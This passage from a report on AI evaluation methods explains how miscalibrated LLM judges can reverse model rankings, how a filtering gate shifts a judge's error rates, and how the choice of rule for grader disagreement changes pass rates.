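Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model requires fewer labels, but it can produce a confident but wrong ranking. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
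| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the uncorrected verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and the formula with shared error rates put it even further behind. The gap between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates was 38 points on Qwen's answers and 9 on Gemma's, so no single pair of rates could describe both. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

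In mathematics, the formula with shared rates turned a virtual tie into a clear win for Qwen, even though the judge's error rates on the two models did not clearly differ. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's gap and the difference between the two gaps, and making a weaker claim when the gaps are small or differ considerably. The study covers two subjects in detail, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

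Labels from several models may make a shared correction safer. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction fitted to labelled feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of human work. It reduced the largest error in the estimated scores to 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the judges. Without a fitted correction, a rule that rejected feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges did so reduced the largest error to 2.8%. That rule suits these judges because they mostly err by accepting too much, but it could do badly with strict judges.

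### Recalibrating after a gate

A gate changes the mix of answers the judge receives, and it can also change the judge's error rates. In the earlier example, the gate rejects 150 of 300 bad refund replies and 7 of 700 good ones, leaving 150 bad and 693 good. If the judge would have rejected all 150 of those bad replies anyway, it still accepts the same 60 bad replies, but out of 150 instead of 300, so its false-pass rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

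The judge accepts about 624 good and 60 bad replies, or 684 of the 843. The table shows what an evaluator would conclude with the old rate and with the new one.

| False-pass rate used | Estimated good replies among the 843 | Estimated bad replies the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, measured before the gate | 736 | 21 |
| 40%, measured after the gate | 693 | 60 |

The old rate overstates the number of good replies by only 6%, but it understates the number of bad replies reaching customers by almost two thirds. If the gate instead removes all the bad replies that the judge would have accepted, the false-pass rate falls to zero and the old rate gives 650 good replies, an underestimate. The old rate remains correct only if the gate's errors and the judge's are independent.

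Prediction-powered inference can fail for the same reason. Before the gate, the judge's pass rate was one point below the true rate. If the gate removes all the bad replies that the judge would have accepted, the judge passes 74% of the remaining replies. Adding the one-point correction measured before the gate gives 75%, but 82% of those replies are good.

The evaluator can sometimes recalibrate the judge without new labels. If the 200 labelled replies were a random sample from before the gate, the evaluator can run the gate on them and recalculate the judge's rates from those that pass. Only about 30 of the 60 bad replies would remain, so the new false-pass rate would be quite uncertain and more labels would help. If the assistant has changed since then, for example because it now revises rejected replies, the evaluator needs a fresh sample.

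Correcting the judge's verdicts cannot recover the 7 good replies that the gate rejected, because they are not among the 843. The evaluator has to estimate their number separately, from the human review of rejected replies. Adding the 7 to the 693 gives the 700 good replies that the assistant wrote. To estimate what customers receive, the evaluator should leave out the 7.

### When experts disagree

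All these corrections need a correct label for each answer. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or that the evaluator has a rule for settling disagreements. The choice of rule can change the result considerably.

| Graders who accept the reply | Replies |
|---|---|
| All three | 60 |
| Two | 12 |
| One | 8 |
| None | 20 |

The pass rate is 60% if all graders must accept an answer, 72% if a majority must, and 80% if one is enough. A correction formula can estimate any of these figures, but it cannot determine which one the company should care about. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and report how often the graders disagreed.

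Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as miscounting the 30 days for returns, and a second look can settle them. Others come from ambiguity in the rubric. One grader may read "please check the size chart" as blaming the customer, while another reads it as helpful advice. The company can decide which reading it wants and add the example to the criterion.

When disagreement among graders is mostly noise, averaging their grades makes the result more reliable. In a 1968 experiment that Nagl describes, 17 law professors in the US all marked one set of essays, with no scoring guide to follow. Reliability was 0.58 for the grades of one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. By the standard formula for averaging graders, three professors would reach about 0.81. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how many people labeled each answer, and a study should report that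 number.

Averaging is the wrong remedy when two different answers are both acceptable. German examination law requires graders not to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong just because it differs from the model solution, though it may get fewer points than a stronger one. A judge that follows the model solution closely could break this rule and still agree with most labels. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on such alternative solutions. An evaluator can test this by including several acceptable answers to the same question among the labelled examples.

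The same problem arises when judges grade interpretation outside law. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Three people rated each of 60 explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the full set. The judge's scores reflected the same broad differences between models as the human ratings, but often diverged from them on individual passages, especially where the meaning was not literal. The paper concludes that such a judge can help screen out weak models but should not replace human readers. People rated only 12 explanations per model, so even the broad pattern is uncertain.

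For such tasks, DeShong and colleagues propose that the judge should agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, a fairer standard than perfect agreement. They have not yet run this test. It needs enough labels, because with only a few, even a poor judge may not differ clearly from the experts. High disagreement among experts also makes the test easier to pass, so the evaluator should first fix the mistakes and ambiguities that cause the disagreement.
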